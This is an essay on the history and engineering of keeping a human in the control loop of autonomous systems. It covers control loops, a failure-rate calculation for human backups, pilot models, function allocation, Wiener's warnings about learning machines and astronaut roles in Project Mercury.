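# Keeping a human in the control loop of autonomous systems: the resilience argument from early engineering to machine learning

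## Control loops, resilience and the human role

Autonomous systems are machines that carry out a task without continuous direction from a person. Examples include autopilots, spacecraft guidance computers, self-driving cars and many programs that rely on machine learning, which derives a program's behaviour from data instead of having a person write it by hand. Since the 1940s, engineers have argued over whether these systems should keep a person in the control loop, the cycle that measures a system's state, compares it with a goal and corrects the difference.

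Resilience is one of the strongest arguments for keeping a human in the control loop. Designers cannot foresee every failure, and a person who is present when an unforeseen one happens may find a way to recover from it. But that person can also cause a failure in a machine that was working properly. Whether the argument succeeds in a given case depends on how often people prevent failures and how often they cause them.

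### A loop, and where the person stands

Cruise control is a simple control loop. The driver sets a desired speed. A sensor measures the actual speed, a controller computes the difference, and the throttle opens or closes to reduce it. On a hill the car slows, the difference grows, and the engine gets more fuel. *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) contrasts this with open-loop control, which means making a plan and executing it. An open-loop cruise control would hold the throttle wherever it gives the right speed on a flat road, and the car would slow down on every climb. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to a control textbook, divides the loop into sensing, computation and actuation. It also lists the drawbacks of feedback, one of which is that sensor noise affects the whole system's behaviour. In cruise control, an error in the measured speed causes an error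 in the actual speed.

With cruise control off, the driver reads the speedometer and works the pedal, and nothing else corrects the speed. The driver is then a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot complete its cycle, or a given action, without a person. With cruise control on, the car holds its speed by itself while the driver watches and can brake at any moment, which makes the driver a human on the loop. An automatic emergency brake may act too fast for any driver to intervene, which leaves the human out of the loop.

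Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the first two arrangements more sharply. With a human in the loop, the process produces no output without that person's contribution, whereas a human on the loop can redirect a process that runs anyway. They illustrate this with a well-known scale that ranks automated systems by how much authority the machine has. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. Although this is only one step among several on the scale, a level 5 system stops if the human falls asleep, while a level 6 system carries on.

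The labels apply to processes, and one machine usually runs several. Baum and Laux describe a vehicle that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to interfere. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, makes a similar point about adaptive cruise control, which also slows the car for obstacles ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is managing speed and distance. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, concludes that the Department of Defense should abandon the vocabulary. That seems more than the example requires, since naming the process removes the ambiguity.

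DiNapoli also complains that the terms set no minimum standard for what the person does, which is harder to answer. A bored operator who approves everything still counts as in the loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report on autonomous weapons, had already faced this problem. It classed weapons as in the loop if they need a human command to fire, on the loop if a human can override them, and out of the loop if neither is true. But it counted some on-the-loop weapons as effectively out of the loop because the human supervision was so limited.

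The human's role also tends to change over a system's life. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop as confidence grows. One, speaking of the energy industry, talked of incrementally releasing the human.

### Reliability and resilience

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its function for a stated time under stated conditions. If an engineer runs a hundred pumps for a year and counts the failures, the resulting failure rate applies only to the conditions of the test. It does not show how the pumps would perform in a flood that nobody thought to include.

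*System Resilience*, an article by Brtis, Cureton and colleagues in an online guide to systems engineering, defines resilience as "the ability to provide required capability when facing adversity". Adversity is any condition that could degrade what the system delivers, whether internal or external, malicious or accidental, expected or unexpected. A resilient system avoids adversity, withstands it or recovers from it. The case for keeping a person in the loop rests mostly on recovery from unexpected adversity, since designers can often automate the response to a failure they have foreseen.

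Recovery need not be complete. *Principles for Resilient Design* (Jackson, 2016) uses the example of US Airways Flight 1549, which came down on the Hudson River in 2009 after hitting a flock of geese. The aircraft could not absorb the collision, but it still had alternative sources of power and control, and a pilot. The airline lost the aircraft, but everyone on board lived. The flight was a failure like any other in terms of reliability, but a success in terms of resilience, because the most important capability, keeping people alive, survived.

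The alternative sources of power on Flight 1549 are an example of redundancy, which means having more than one way to perform a function so that one failure does not end it. Jackson separates physical redundancy, which uses identical parts, from functional redundancy, which uses physically different means to the same end. Two identical pumps protect against a worn bearing but not against a design fault, because both pumps have it. Much of the appeal of a human backup is that a person is about as different from a computer as a backup can be. Systems engineers have made a rule of using people this way, and SEBoK's *Human in the loop (glossary)* (2024) gives the phrase as the name of a resilience principle.

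### Three reasons for keeping a person

Resilience is only one reason to keep a human in the loop. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) say that policymakers who require a human seldom specify what the human is for. They list nine possible roles, including a "warm body" role that exists to preserve a job. Three broader reasons account for most of the engineering and policy debate.

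The resilience argument is that a human in the loop can help a system recover from failure. Crootof and colleagues give the example of pilots who take over when the autopilot sends the plane into a nosedive. The argument is a claim about the failure rate, so evidence can refute it. If a system crashes more often with a pilot than without one, the argument fails for that system.

Authority and accountability are a separate reason for keeping a human in the loop. Some decisions seem to require a person who is entitled to make them and who will answer for them afterwards. DiNapoli reports that US policy prohibits executive agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Few people would drop that rule if they learned that a computer made fewer mistakes. A lower error rate also does not answer Human Rights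 Watch's argument that if a fully autonomous weapon committed a crime, it would be hard to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer responsible, and no court could punish the robot.

A person may also supply information that the machine lacks. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The physician knows that this patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse one. The software is working as designed, but with incomplete information. Some machine learning systems routinely send a human annotator the examples about which their predictions are least certain, so that the annotator can label them. This reason is the most likely of the three to stop applying. Once the patient's record includes a field for refusing transfusions and the software reads it, the physician is no longer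 needed to supply that information.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, find much the same division in the history of the phrase. In aviation, the human was there to prevent unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, to provide training data through their interactions. They argue that all three roles now fall to the user of an AI agent, a program that carries out many-step tasks with some independence. One click on an "approve" button can serve all three purposes, so it is easy to defend the button with whichever one is convenient. The history that follows traces the resilience argument and compares it with the other two where they arise.

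### The resilience argument as a calculation

Suppose the automation fails in a fraction p of operations. When it fails, the person fails to recover the situation with probability r. When the automation works properly, the person spoils the operation with probability q, perhaps by taking over needlessly or misreading a display. The numbers below are made up to show how the argument works.

With the person present, an operation can end in failure in two ways. Either the automation fails and the person does not recover it, or the automation works and the person spoils it. The total probability of failure is therefore

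pr + (1 − p)q.

Without the person it is simply p. The person helps only if the total is smaller than p, and rearranging gives the break-even condition:

q < p(1 − r)/(1 − p).

If p = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the automation fails 100 times in 10,000 operations, and the person rescues 90 of those. Keeping the person in the loop reduces total failures if they spoil fewer than 90 of the 9,900 operations that would have gone well without them. This requires q to be below about 0.009, or one operation in 110, which a trained operator might well achieve.

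If the automation improves until p = 0.0001 and the person performs as before, a million operations produce 100 failures, of which the person still rescues 90. To prevent more failures than they cause, the person must now spoil fewer than 90 of the 999,900 sound operations. The limit on q drops to about 0.00009, or one in 11,000, so the person has to be more careful as the automation improves.

An operator who spoils one sound operation in a thousand can cut total failures from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent with the weaker machine, but raise them tenfold, from 0.01 percent to about 0.1 percent, with the better one. More training in emergencies would not help much, because even an operator who recovered every failure would have to keep q below p/(1 − p), or about one in 10,000 for the better machine, to reduce total failures.

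At the other extreme, when the automation is bad enough, almost any human reviewer improves the results. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, which Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud and which a later audit found to have an error rate of 93 percent. With p = 0.93, the limit on q exceeds 1 for any reviewer who catches at least a tenth of the errors, so even a reviewer who got every sound case wrong would reduce the total number of errors. When a human did review the cases, 44 percent of the alleged frauds still turned out to be wrong, which is a very poor result but a large improvement.

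The calculation treats every failure as equally bad, but failures often differ in the harm they do. A needless emergency stop causes a few minutes' delay, whereas a missed collision may kill people. Sheridan and Parasuraman, in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a fuller criterion for choosing between a person and a machine to detect failures. It includes the misses and false alarms of each, the prior probability of failure, and the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions. The simple condition can also account for differences in harm. If a spoiled operation does only a hundredth of the harm of an unrecovered failure, the limit on q becomes a hundred times looser, and a person could spoil nearly one operation in a hundred and still be worth adding to even the better machine. The resilience argument is therefore strongest where the person can bring the system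 to a safe state with little harm, such as by stopping a train. It is much weaker for an aircraft, which cannot stop in the air.

An operator cannot choose r and q separately, because intervening at the slightest doubt means missing few failures but spoiling many sound operations. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models error detection and shows that, without a limit or penalty on false alarms, a checker could detect every error by rejecting everything. To miss fewer errors at the same rate of false alarms, the checker needs better evidence, which in the model comes from human skill, more inspection steps, or an automated aid.

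A gate exposes every operation to human error, including forgetting to open it. A switch exposes fewer operations, but the person must first notice that something has gone wrong. Baum and Laux point out that this takes sustained vigilance without the engagement that comes from taking part. Moving a person from in the loop to on the loop may therefore lower q and raise r.

### Common-cause failure

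So far we have assumed that r stays at 0.1 whatever goes wrong with the automation, which is generous. A common-cause failure is a single event that disables both a component and its backup, and the backup can be a person.

If a cruise control's speed sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller opens the throttle. A driver who checks a speedometer that uses the same sensor sees nothing wrong, but might still notice the fault from the engine noise and the passing scenery. An operator in a windowless control room may have no way to notice a similar fault.

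If half of the automation's failures blind the person in this way, and the person handles the other half as well as before, r is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The person now rescues 45% of the failures instead of 90%, which halves the limit on q. The last column below is for the operator who spoils one sound operation in a thousand.

| Automation fails (p) | Person fails to recover (r) | q must be below | Total failure if q = 0.001 |
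|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0091 | 0.0020 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.0045 | 0.0065 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.00009 | 0.0010 |
| 0.0001 | 0.55 | 0.000045 | 0.0011 |

The common cause more than triples the total number of failures with the weaker machine but hardly changes it with the better one, where the person's own mistakes already account for nearly all failures.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 shows how bad the blinding can be. According to Crootof and colleagues, a mechanical failure coincided with instruments that showed an open valve as closed, and the plant had no instrument to show whether water covered the reactor core. The staff responded to what they could see, and their response uncovered the core. The faulty display hid the failure from the people who were supposed to recover from it and also led them to make it worse. The calculation does not capture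 this second effect, because it has only a single number for failing to recover.

Multiplying the machine's failure rate by the person's gives the rate at which both fail only if the two fail independently. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) includes independence among its formal assumptions and describes the corresponding setting as idealised, since neither the human nor the algorithm has access to the other's output when making a judgment. A person who monitors an automatic system has access to its output by definition.

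Engineers can restore some independence by giving the person a separate sensor or a window. This works less well when the person's own judgment depends on the system. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an automated early-warning system in an intensive care unit and whose perception of danger in a patient has, after long use, come to resemble the system's models. The clinician can still override any alert, but the system has partly shaped the judgment used to do so.

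## The operator as a component of the loop, 1943–1967

Before the Second World War, engineers could write equations for an aircraft but not for the pilot steering it. In 1930 two aeronautical researchers, W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan, thought the task almost impossible because a pilot who handled one machine according to certain laws would change those laws, perhaps without noticing, on moving to another. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, quote the remark but think a bigger obstacle was the lack of a quantitative theory of feedback. A usable theory became available in the early 1940s, when armies needed one for their guns.

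### Measuring the gunner

On a power-driven gun, a person called the layer watched the error of aim and moved a handle to keep the gun on target, and a motor turned the gun. Engineers could describe the motor using the theory of servomechanisms, feedback devices that drive a mechanism to a commanded position. Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer in England, wanted to extend that theory to the layer. He recorded the error of aim and the movement of the handle while people tracked a simulated moving target, and looked for a law connecting the two. He hoped it would be roughly linear, so that twice the error produced twice the response, because the theory was well developed only for linear systems.

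Tustin found a linear law that approximated the gun layers' nonlinear responses well enough to be useful. The speed of the handle depended on the error and its rate of change, after a delay that matched what physiologists knew of nerve transmission. Responding to the rate of change lets the layer ease off as the gun closes on the target, before the error reaches zero. The part of the layer's output that the law doesn't explain is called the remnant. It looks random and acts as noise in the control loop, so even a skilled operator disturbs the machine slightly while steering it.

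Kenneth Craik, a psychologist at Cambridge, wrote a report on control mechanisms and tank gunnery for the Medical Research Council in 1944. His two papers on the operator as part of a control system were published in 1947 and 1948, after his death. Craik described the operator in engineering terms, as a sensor, a computer, an amplifier and a mechanical linkage. But the tracking records showed that operators made corrections in separate steps, about half a second apart. They could not revise a movement until it was finished. On Craik's account, the operator closes the loop only intermittently, and a smooth law like Tustin's averages over the steps.

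### The crossover model

After the war, the US Navy and Air Force paid for similar measurements of pilots. The American control engineer Duane McRuer and his collaborators eventually condensed the results into one formula, the crossover model. *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems* (McRuer, Graham and colleagues, 1965), written for the Air Force, describes the work in detail.

In a typical experiment, the operator watched a screen that showed only the error between a wandering target signal and the output of a simulated machine. The operator pressed a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger to keep the error at zero. The target signal looked random, so there was no pattern to learn. Under these conditions, person and machine together turn an error into a correction according to approximately this factor:

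w e^(−jft) / (jf).

Here f is the frequency of the error, or how fast it swings back and forth, in radians per second. One cycle is 2π radians, so one cycle per second is about 6.3 radians per second. The effective delay t is the time between an error and the response to it. At the crossover frequency w, the correction is as large as the error. Engineers use j, the square root of −1, to keep track of timing. Dividing by j delays the correction by a quarter of a cycle, and the term e^(−jft) delays it by a further ft radians.

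For an error of frequency f, the size of the correction relative to the error is w/f. The loop therefore removes nearly all of an error that swings much more slowly than w, and almost none of one that swings much faster. An operator who wants a tighter loop responds more strongly, which raises w.

The delay limits how far this can go. A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes in the wrong direction and adds to the error. The division by j already accounts for a quarter of a cycle, so the delay has to contribute only another quarter, or π/2 radians. It does so at the frequency f = π/(2t). If the correction at that frequency is as large as the error, the loop oscillates indefinitely, and if it is larger, the oscillation grows. For the loop to be stable, w must be below π/(2t), which is the same as

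wt < π/2.

With a delay of 0.25 seconds, w must stay below about 6.3 radians per second, or one cycle per second. If the operator works through a radio link that adds one second, the total delay is 1.25 seconds and the limit falls to about 1.26 radians per second, or one cycle every five seconds. The loop can then respond only a fifth as fast, even though the operator is as quick as before. A working loop also needs some margin. At half the limit, the operator on the link can correct only errors that take longer than about ten seconds per cycle.

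Engineers deal with this by nesting the loops, giving the fast inner loops to machines and the slow outer ones to people. In an aircraft, an automatic inner loop corrects for gusts within a fraction of a second, while the pilot closes an outer loop that sets the attitude or heading for the inner loop to hold. Heading errors build up slowly enough for a person to correct, even with a fair amount of delay.

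This also limits the resilience argument. A person in the outer loop can recover from a failure there, or from one that develops slowly. If a fast inner loop fails, the person can take over only if the machine is still slow enough for a human to control without that loop; otherwise, the backup has to be another machine.

### Adapting to the machine

Crowley and Skan were right that pilots change their methods from one machine to the next, but they could not have known that the changes follow a pattern. McRuer and Krendel illustrate this pattern with six simulated machines. A highly trained instructor pilot controlled five of them, and a less practised subject who was not a pilot controlled the one in the first row.

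| What the stick controls | A comparable task | How the operator responded to the error | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Aircraft attitude with an automatic system that holds the commanded angle | By accumulating it over time | 0.18 |
| Rate of movement | Steering a car at moderate speed | In proportion to it | 0.14 |
| Rate of movement, after a lag | Rolling a conventional aircraft | In proportion to it, plus its rate of change | 0.16 |
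| Acceleration | Turning a spacecraft with its automatic damper off | Mainly to its rate of change | 0.43 |
| An unstable machine | Holding an aircraft's heading with the rudder | In proportion to it | 0.07 |
| An unstable machine with a lag | Pitching an unstable aircraft | In proportion to it, plus its rate of change | 0.20 |

The operators behave differently from row to row, but in each case they compensate for what the machine lacks. Person and machine together fit the crossover model in the first four rows, and in the last two they fit it at frequencies well above the rate at which the machine diverges. Nobody could write one law for the pilot, as Crowley and Skan had said, but because the pilot compensates in this way, one law can describe the pilot and machine combined.

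This adaptation can slow the operator. When the stick controls acceleration, the operator has to anticipate, and the delay is three times as long as when the stick controls rate. By the crossover formula, the limit on w drops from about 11 radians per second to under 4. An automatic damper makes a spacecraft respond to the stick much as in the second row, so adding a fast inner loop to the machine also makes the person faster in the outer loop. McRuer and Krendel list other drawbacks of adaptation, including stress, concentration and "a reduced potential for coping with the unexpected". A pilot working hard to hold a difficult machine steady has less attention left for an unforeseen failure.

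A person is attractive as a backup in large part because they can adapt when a failure changes how the machine behaves, which a fixed controller cannot do. But the operators in these experiments had practised extensively on machines that stayed the same. The results show that people can learn to control very different machines, but not that they can switch between them at the moment of a failure.

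The spacecraft damper shows why the switch matters. With the damper working, the operator responds in proportion to the error. If the damper fails and the operator carries on in the same way, the stick produces an acceleration proportional to the error, as a spring does to a weight. A weight on a frictionless spring oscillates indefinitely, and any delay in the operator's response makes the oscillation grow. The operator can cause this by continuing to respond in the way that was correct just before the damper failed.

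### Dividing the work

While control engineers were measuring how people steer, psychologists were studying function allocation, the question of which tasks should go to people and which to machines. The best-known document on the subject is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report on air traffic control by ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. It considered four possible systems. The first was fully automatic. In the second, people monitored the automation. In the third, people performed certain critical functions within a semi-automatic system, and in the fourth they kept primary control with help from better displays and computers. Later writers divided the same range into finer levels of automation.

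Fitts and colleagues compared what people and machines do well in order to choose among such systems. They concluded that people were better than the machines of 1951 at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising and using flexible procedures, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once. Their comparison became known as the Fitts list.

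Improvisation and judgement are the entries that matter most for resilience. Fitts and colleagues argued that a machine tries only as many kinds of solution as its designer planned for, while a person may try many more. They considered this flexibility a form of insurance against complete breakdown. Judgement lets a well-trained controller respond to an unfamiliar emergency by drawing on similar ones, including some the controller has only heard about. These two entries are an early version of the resilience argument, and Fitts and colleagues counted adaptation to "a unique and unforeseen problem" among the greatest benefits of including people.

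Fitts and colleagues had little evidence for this claim. Their main example was that automatic telephone dial systems had broken down completely under the load of calls in a disaster. Informed opinion was that human switchboard operators would have got at least some of the calls through, but this was a guess. Fitts and colleagues acknowledged that any general conclusion from the example was highly problematical.

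Fitts and colleagues had better evidence for a conclusion on the other side, that people are poor monitors. In experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, people who watched for rare signals became less likely to notice them as the watch went on. Fitts and colleagues warned against assuming that someone can watch a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down. To make sensible decisions, that person would need to know the traffic situation at the moment of the failure and for a short time before it, but monitoring is one of the worst jobs for keeping a person alert.

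Operators also need time to take over. The report cites a flight experiment in which pilots were blindfolded and disoriented, then shown either their instruments or the ground and told to level the aircraft. On average, they began moving the controls after 1.55 seconds with instruments and 1.35 seconds with a view outside. These figures are not directly comparable with the delays in the table above, which come from people already engaged in steering. Still, the difference, roughly a factor of ten in the best cases, gives some idea of how much longer people take to respond when they enter the loop from outside.

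A pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might also gradually lose some skill in manual control, and would then be least practised at what an emergency required.

Fitts and colleagues therefore recommended giving people active work and having machines monitor people, rather than having people monitor machines. For instance, equipment should prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace. Railways already worked this way, with people keeping the traffic moving and automatic devices serving as the main safeguard against collisions. In terms of the earlier calculation, active work lowers r, the chance that the person fails to recover from a failure, and automatic checks lower q, the chance that the person spoils a sound operation. The recommendation was controversial. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, expected some readers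 to dispute the claim that people are poor monitors and wanted research to settle it.

Others sought good performance by asking less of the operator. In *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems* (1954), Birmingham and Taylor of the US Naval Research Laboratory argued from experiments that people respond more precisely and consistently when their task is simpler, at least for short periods. They concluded that the equipment should leave the operator nothing to do but act as a simple amplifier, moving the control in proportion to the visible error. The equipment would do any accumulating over time and any anticipation. For example, a display can combine the error with its rate of change, so the pilot can keep a needle centred without judging how fast the aircraft is closing on its path.

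McRuer and Krendel's later measurements support this design as a way to get precise control, since operators' delay was shortest when they could respond in simple proportion to the error. It is much less convincing as a way to prepare people for failures. A pilot who has only ever centred a needle has had little practice at judging rates, and will need that skill if the computer driving the needle fails. The design also makes no use of the operator's improvisation or judgement, which were the main reasons for wanting a person in the loop.

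### Jordan's objection

By the early 1960s, function allocation had a poor reputation among its practitioners. A decade of research had produced no systematic method for deciding which tasks to give to people and which to machines. In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued that the problem lay in comparing the two. To judge whether a person or a machine is better at a task, an engineer needs a description of the task that applies equally to both. But an engineer with such a precise description can usually build a machine to do the task, and the machine will probably do it better. People therefore tend to lose any comparison that an engineer can make. For example, Birmingham and Taylor's operator acts as a simple amplifier, so a machine can easily replace him.

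Jordan proposed that people and machines are complementary rather than comparable. Machines are consistent but inflexible, and people are flexible but inconsistent. On this view, a designer should ask how the two can work together on a task, not which one should do it.

The objection to the list is sound, but it gives the designer less to work with. A list of strengths gives an answer, even if it is the wrong one, whereas "complementary" does not indicate whether a person should operate a particular valve. This may be partly why progress was slow. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, found that researchers had done little to settle the allocation of roles more than sixty years after recognising the problem. Dekker and Woods (2002) developed a stronger form of the objection. They argued that automating one part of people's work changes the rest of it and forces them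 to adapt their skills and routines, so a count of who does what misses the main effect.

Jordan's objection does not defeat the resilience argument, because the break-even condition does not require the person to be better than the machine. Even someone who would be hopeless at running the machine alone can meet it. Dekker and Woods's version is a more serious objection. It implies that a designer cannot measure r and q once for a person and reuse the values for a new machine, because the new machine changes the job and how well the person does it.

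### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The crossover model assumes that the operator understands what the machine is doing but is slow to respond. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who had popularised cybernetics, the study of control and communication, thought that learning machines would break this assumption. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), he warned that people might be too slow to control machines they had built, just as a driver may react too late to avoid hitting a wall. With a learning machine, the operator also needs time to work out what the machine is doing, and Wiener thought this could take until long after the machine had finished its task.

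Wiener's example was a program that played checkers. A simple program scores each possible move by factors such as the pieces gained or lost and their mobility, using fixed weights. A learning program also examines past games and adjusts the weights to favour those that go with winning. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could clearly beat its programmer. The programmer had chosen the factors but no longer had an effective understanding of how the machine reached its decisions.

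A person who can stop a machine also needs timely information about what it is doing. Wiener compared the lack of such information to ataxia, a condition in which the patient's muscles work but send back no information about the position of the limbs, so that the patient cannot stand. The problem can arise even when the machine is not particularly fast. Wiener imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have stopped production at any time during those months but did not know it was necessary.

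Wiener wanted human understanding to keep pace with the machine's performance. Where it could not, and people could not intervene in time, he wrote that "we had better be quite sure" that the purpose put into the machine was the one they really wanted. This is sensible advice, but it gives up on the resilience argument, because if nobody can step in later, the outcome depends entirely on what the designers foresaw.

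Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the best-known learning checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argues that, apart from an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied. Samuel did not change his mind, and in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he called the field neither a myth nor a threat. Commenting later on an earlier and calmer Wiener paper, he referred in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* to Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

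Wiener's warning about speed does not depend on machines having a will. Samuel was right that a checkers program wants nothing, and Wiener invited that reply with his stories of genies and magic brooms. But the bottle factory ruins its owner by following its instructions exactly. Samuel's program had only the intentions he gave it, yet he could not have predicted its moves well enough to beat it. His exception for malfunctions is also a large one when deciding whether to keep a person in the loop, since recovering from malfunctions is one of that person's main jobs.

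## The pilot as backup in early spaceflight, 1958–1969

Recovering from malfunctions became urgent in 1958, when the newly formed NASA began Project Mercury, its programme to put a person into orbit. The available rockets were ballistic missiles, which often failed. Mercury needed both missile engineers, who were used to having nobody on board, and aviation engineers, who were used to relying on the pilot. The two groups disagreed about what the astronaut's role should be.

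### Passenger or pilot

Joachim Kuettner, an engineer and test pilot, led the work of making the Army's Redstone missile safe enough to carry a person. *Man-Rating the Machines*, a chapter of NASA's official history of Mercury, quotes his comparison of aviation and missile engineering. He wrote that in aviation the pilot's own decisions probably contributed most to his safety, and that nobody had ever needed an automatic escape system. Missile engineers had spent twenty years developing automatic control but had never had to think about rescue. They had no reason to save a warhead once a flight had gone wrong, because it was useless anywhere except on its target.

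Kuettner's colleagues at the Army Ballistic Missile Agency in Huntsville, Alabama, thought of the astronaut as an "occupant" or "passenger" and wanted to make his safety automatic. In 1959 one of them, Fred Brandner, proposed to monitor three things during launch: the rocket's attitude and rate of turn, its electrical supply, and the pressure in its combustion chamber. If any of these went outside its limits, the capsule would separate from the rocket and come down by parachute. Brandner pointed out that a huge number of components might fail, but many of the failures would have the same few effects, so it would be enough to detect those. A sensor for every component would clutter the missile and make it less safe.

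This answers the resilience argument better than it may seem to, because the designers of such a system have to foresee only the effects of a failure, not the failure itself. But the system can respond to those effects only by abandoning the flight.

The aviation engineers were strongest in the Space Task Group, the NASA team that ran Mercury, and they wanted fewer aborts. In Kuettner's terms, Huntsville wanted "positive redundancy", to ensure an abort whenever one was necessary, while the Space Task Group wanted more "negative redundancy", to avoid an abort unless it was essential. The same trade-off applies to any monitor, since a more sensitive trigger misses fewer failures but aborts more sound flights. Engineers within the Space Task Group also argued over whether the astronaut should be "in the loop" or "out of the loop" for particular tasks. Most voted to make the astronaut as active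 as possible.

John Pierce, the research chief of Bell Telephone Laboratories and a pioneer of communications satellites, thought this was a mistake. He said that "a skilled space pilot with his hands itching for the controls" was all it would take to ruin everything. His objection concerns q, the chance that the person spoils a sound operation. It applies especially to good pilots, because they are used to flying and an automatic capsule gives them almost nothing to do.

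Pierce gave no figures, but his opponents had none either. Brigadier General Homer Boushey of the Air Force had predicted in January 1959 that, on grounds of reliability alone, "man will more than pay his way". In August, McDonnell Aircraft, which was building the capsule, presented reliability calculations in which it set the crew's reliability at 1. It thus assumed that the astronaut would never make a mistake, and therefore that Pierce was wrong.

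McDonnell's goals for the longest planned mission were a 78 percent chance of success and a 99 percent chance that the astronaut would survive. By the company's figures, nearly all the risk to the mission came from the rocket, which had only a 79 percent chance of working. The astronaut was much more likely to survive because an escape system could pull the capsule away from a failing rocket. Since this equipment protected the astronaut from the biggest danger, a pilot could be useful as a backup mainly after launch.

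Donald Slayton, one of the seven Mercury astronauts, defended the pilot's role before the Society of Experimental Test Pilots on 9 October 1959. An engineer had said, half seriously, that Mercury would be much simpler without the astronaut. Slayton replied that eliminating the astronaut would mean that man had no place in space. A military man had wondered whether a chimpanzee or the village idiot might do as well, and Slayton answered that experimental test pilots were the people best trained to collect valid data quickly under adverse conditions. He also warned his audience that if non-pilots could do the job, pilots might soon be obsolete.

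None of this is a resilience argument. The remark about dinosaurs is about jobs. Slayton's first reply assumes that people should go into space, which was the purpose of Mercury but doesn't settle who should work the controls. His second reply is about gathering information, and a well-trained passenger could do some of that too.

Christopher Kraft, Mercury's chief flight director, spoke at the same meeting but didn't give his own opinion of the astronaut's role. Years later he wrote that the designers had made the systems automatic because nobody knew what a person could do in space. Adding a person to the loop then changed the philosophy "180 degrees", he said, because the mission's success came to depend on the astronaut backing up automatic equipment that could fail.

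### Mercury's failures in orbit

In *The Pilot's Role During Mercury Systems Failures*, Boynton (1964), of NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, reviewed the two unmanned and four manned Mercury flights that reached orbit between 1961 and 1963. Every flight had at least one malfunction. For each malfunction, Boynton examined what the pilot had done about it or, on the unmanned flights, what a pilot could have done.

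Two of the flights come close to a controlled comparison. In November 1961, a small thruster failed on a capsule carrying a chimpanzee. The larger thrusters kept firing in its place and used so much fuel that controllers brought the capsule down after two of its three planned orbits. Less than three months later, four small thrusters failed on John Glenn's flight. Glenn switched to manual control and completed all three orbits.

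Scott Carpenter's flight in May 1962 had a more mixed result. A scanner that measured the capsule's pitch against the horizon gave false readings. The automatic system would fire the braking rockets only if the capsule's measured attitude was within set limits, and the false readings put it outside them. Ground commands were subject to the same limits, so only the pilot could bypass them. Carpenter did so, but while hurriedly correcting the pitch he let the capsule swing about 27 degrees sideways, and he landed about 250 nautical miles beyond the target.

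Carpenter made the landing less accurate. Boynton estimated that an automatic firing would have missed by only about 50 nautical miles. But Carpenter may also have saved his own life, because the automatic system might never have fired. The capsule would then have stayed in orbit until the thin upper atmosphere slowed it down days later, after the life support supplies had run out.

Gordon Cooper's flight in May 1963 provided the best evidence for keeping the pilot as a backup. On the nineteenth of 22 orbits, moisture began short-circuiting the automatic control system. Cooper lost the automatic controls and then the attitude indicators on his instrument panel. He lined up the capsule, fired the rockets, and controlled the reentry by hand, landing about four miles from the recovery ship.

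Boynton also credited Walter Schirra with correcting a partly blocked coolant valve that had made his pressure suit too hot. This is a weaker example because the fault would not have mattered in an unmanned capsule, which has no suit to cool.

From these flights, Boynton concluded that the pilot had an "irreplaceable capacity" to deal with the unpredictable events that nearly always occur. He reported that, because of Mercury, many systems in NASA's next two spacecraft, Gemini and Apollo, had manual control as their primary or only mode. He added that a machine able to replace the pilot would be too heavy and complex for the technology of the day. This last point was reasonable in 1964, but it depended on the weight of electronics, which soon fell greatly.

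### The weight of a pilot

Carrying a pilot also adds weight. The Air Force planned to launch Dyna-Soar, a winged glider, on a rocket and have a pilot fly it back through the atmosphere. In *Pilot Factors Influencing Dyna-Soar Glider Design*, Campbell and Shepler put the weight of the pilot and his suit at 194 pounds. With a seat, windows, instruments, cooling and 729 pounds of escape equipment, the total came to about 1,400 pounds.

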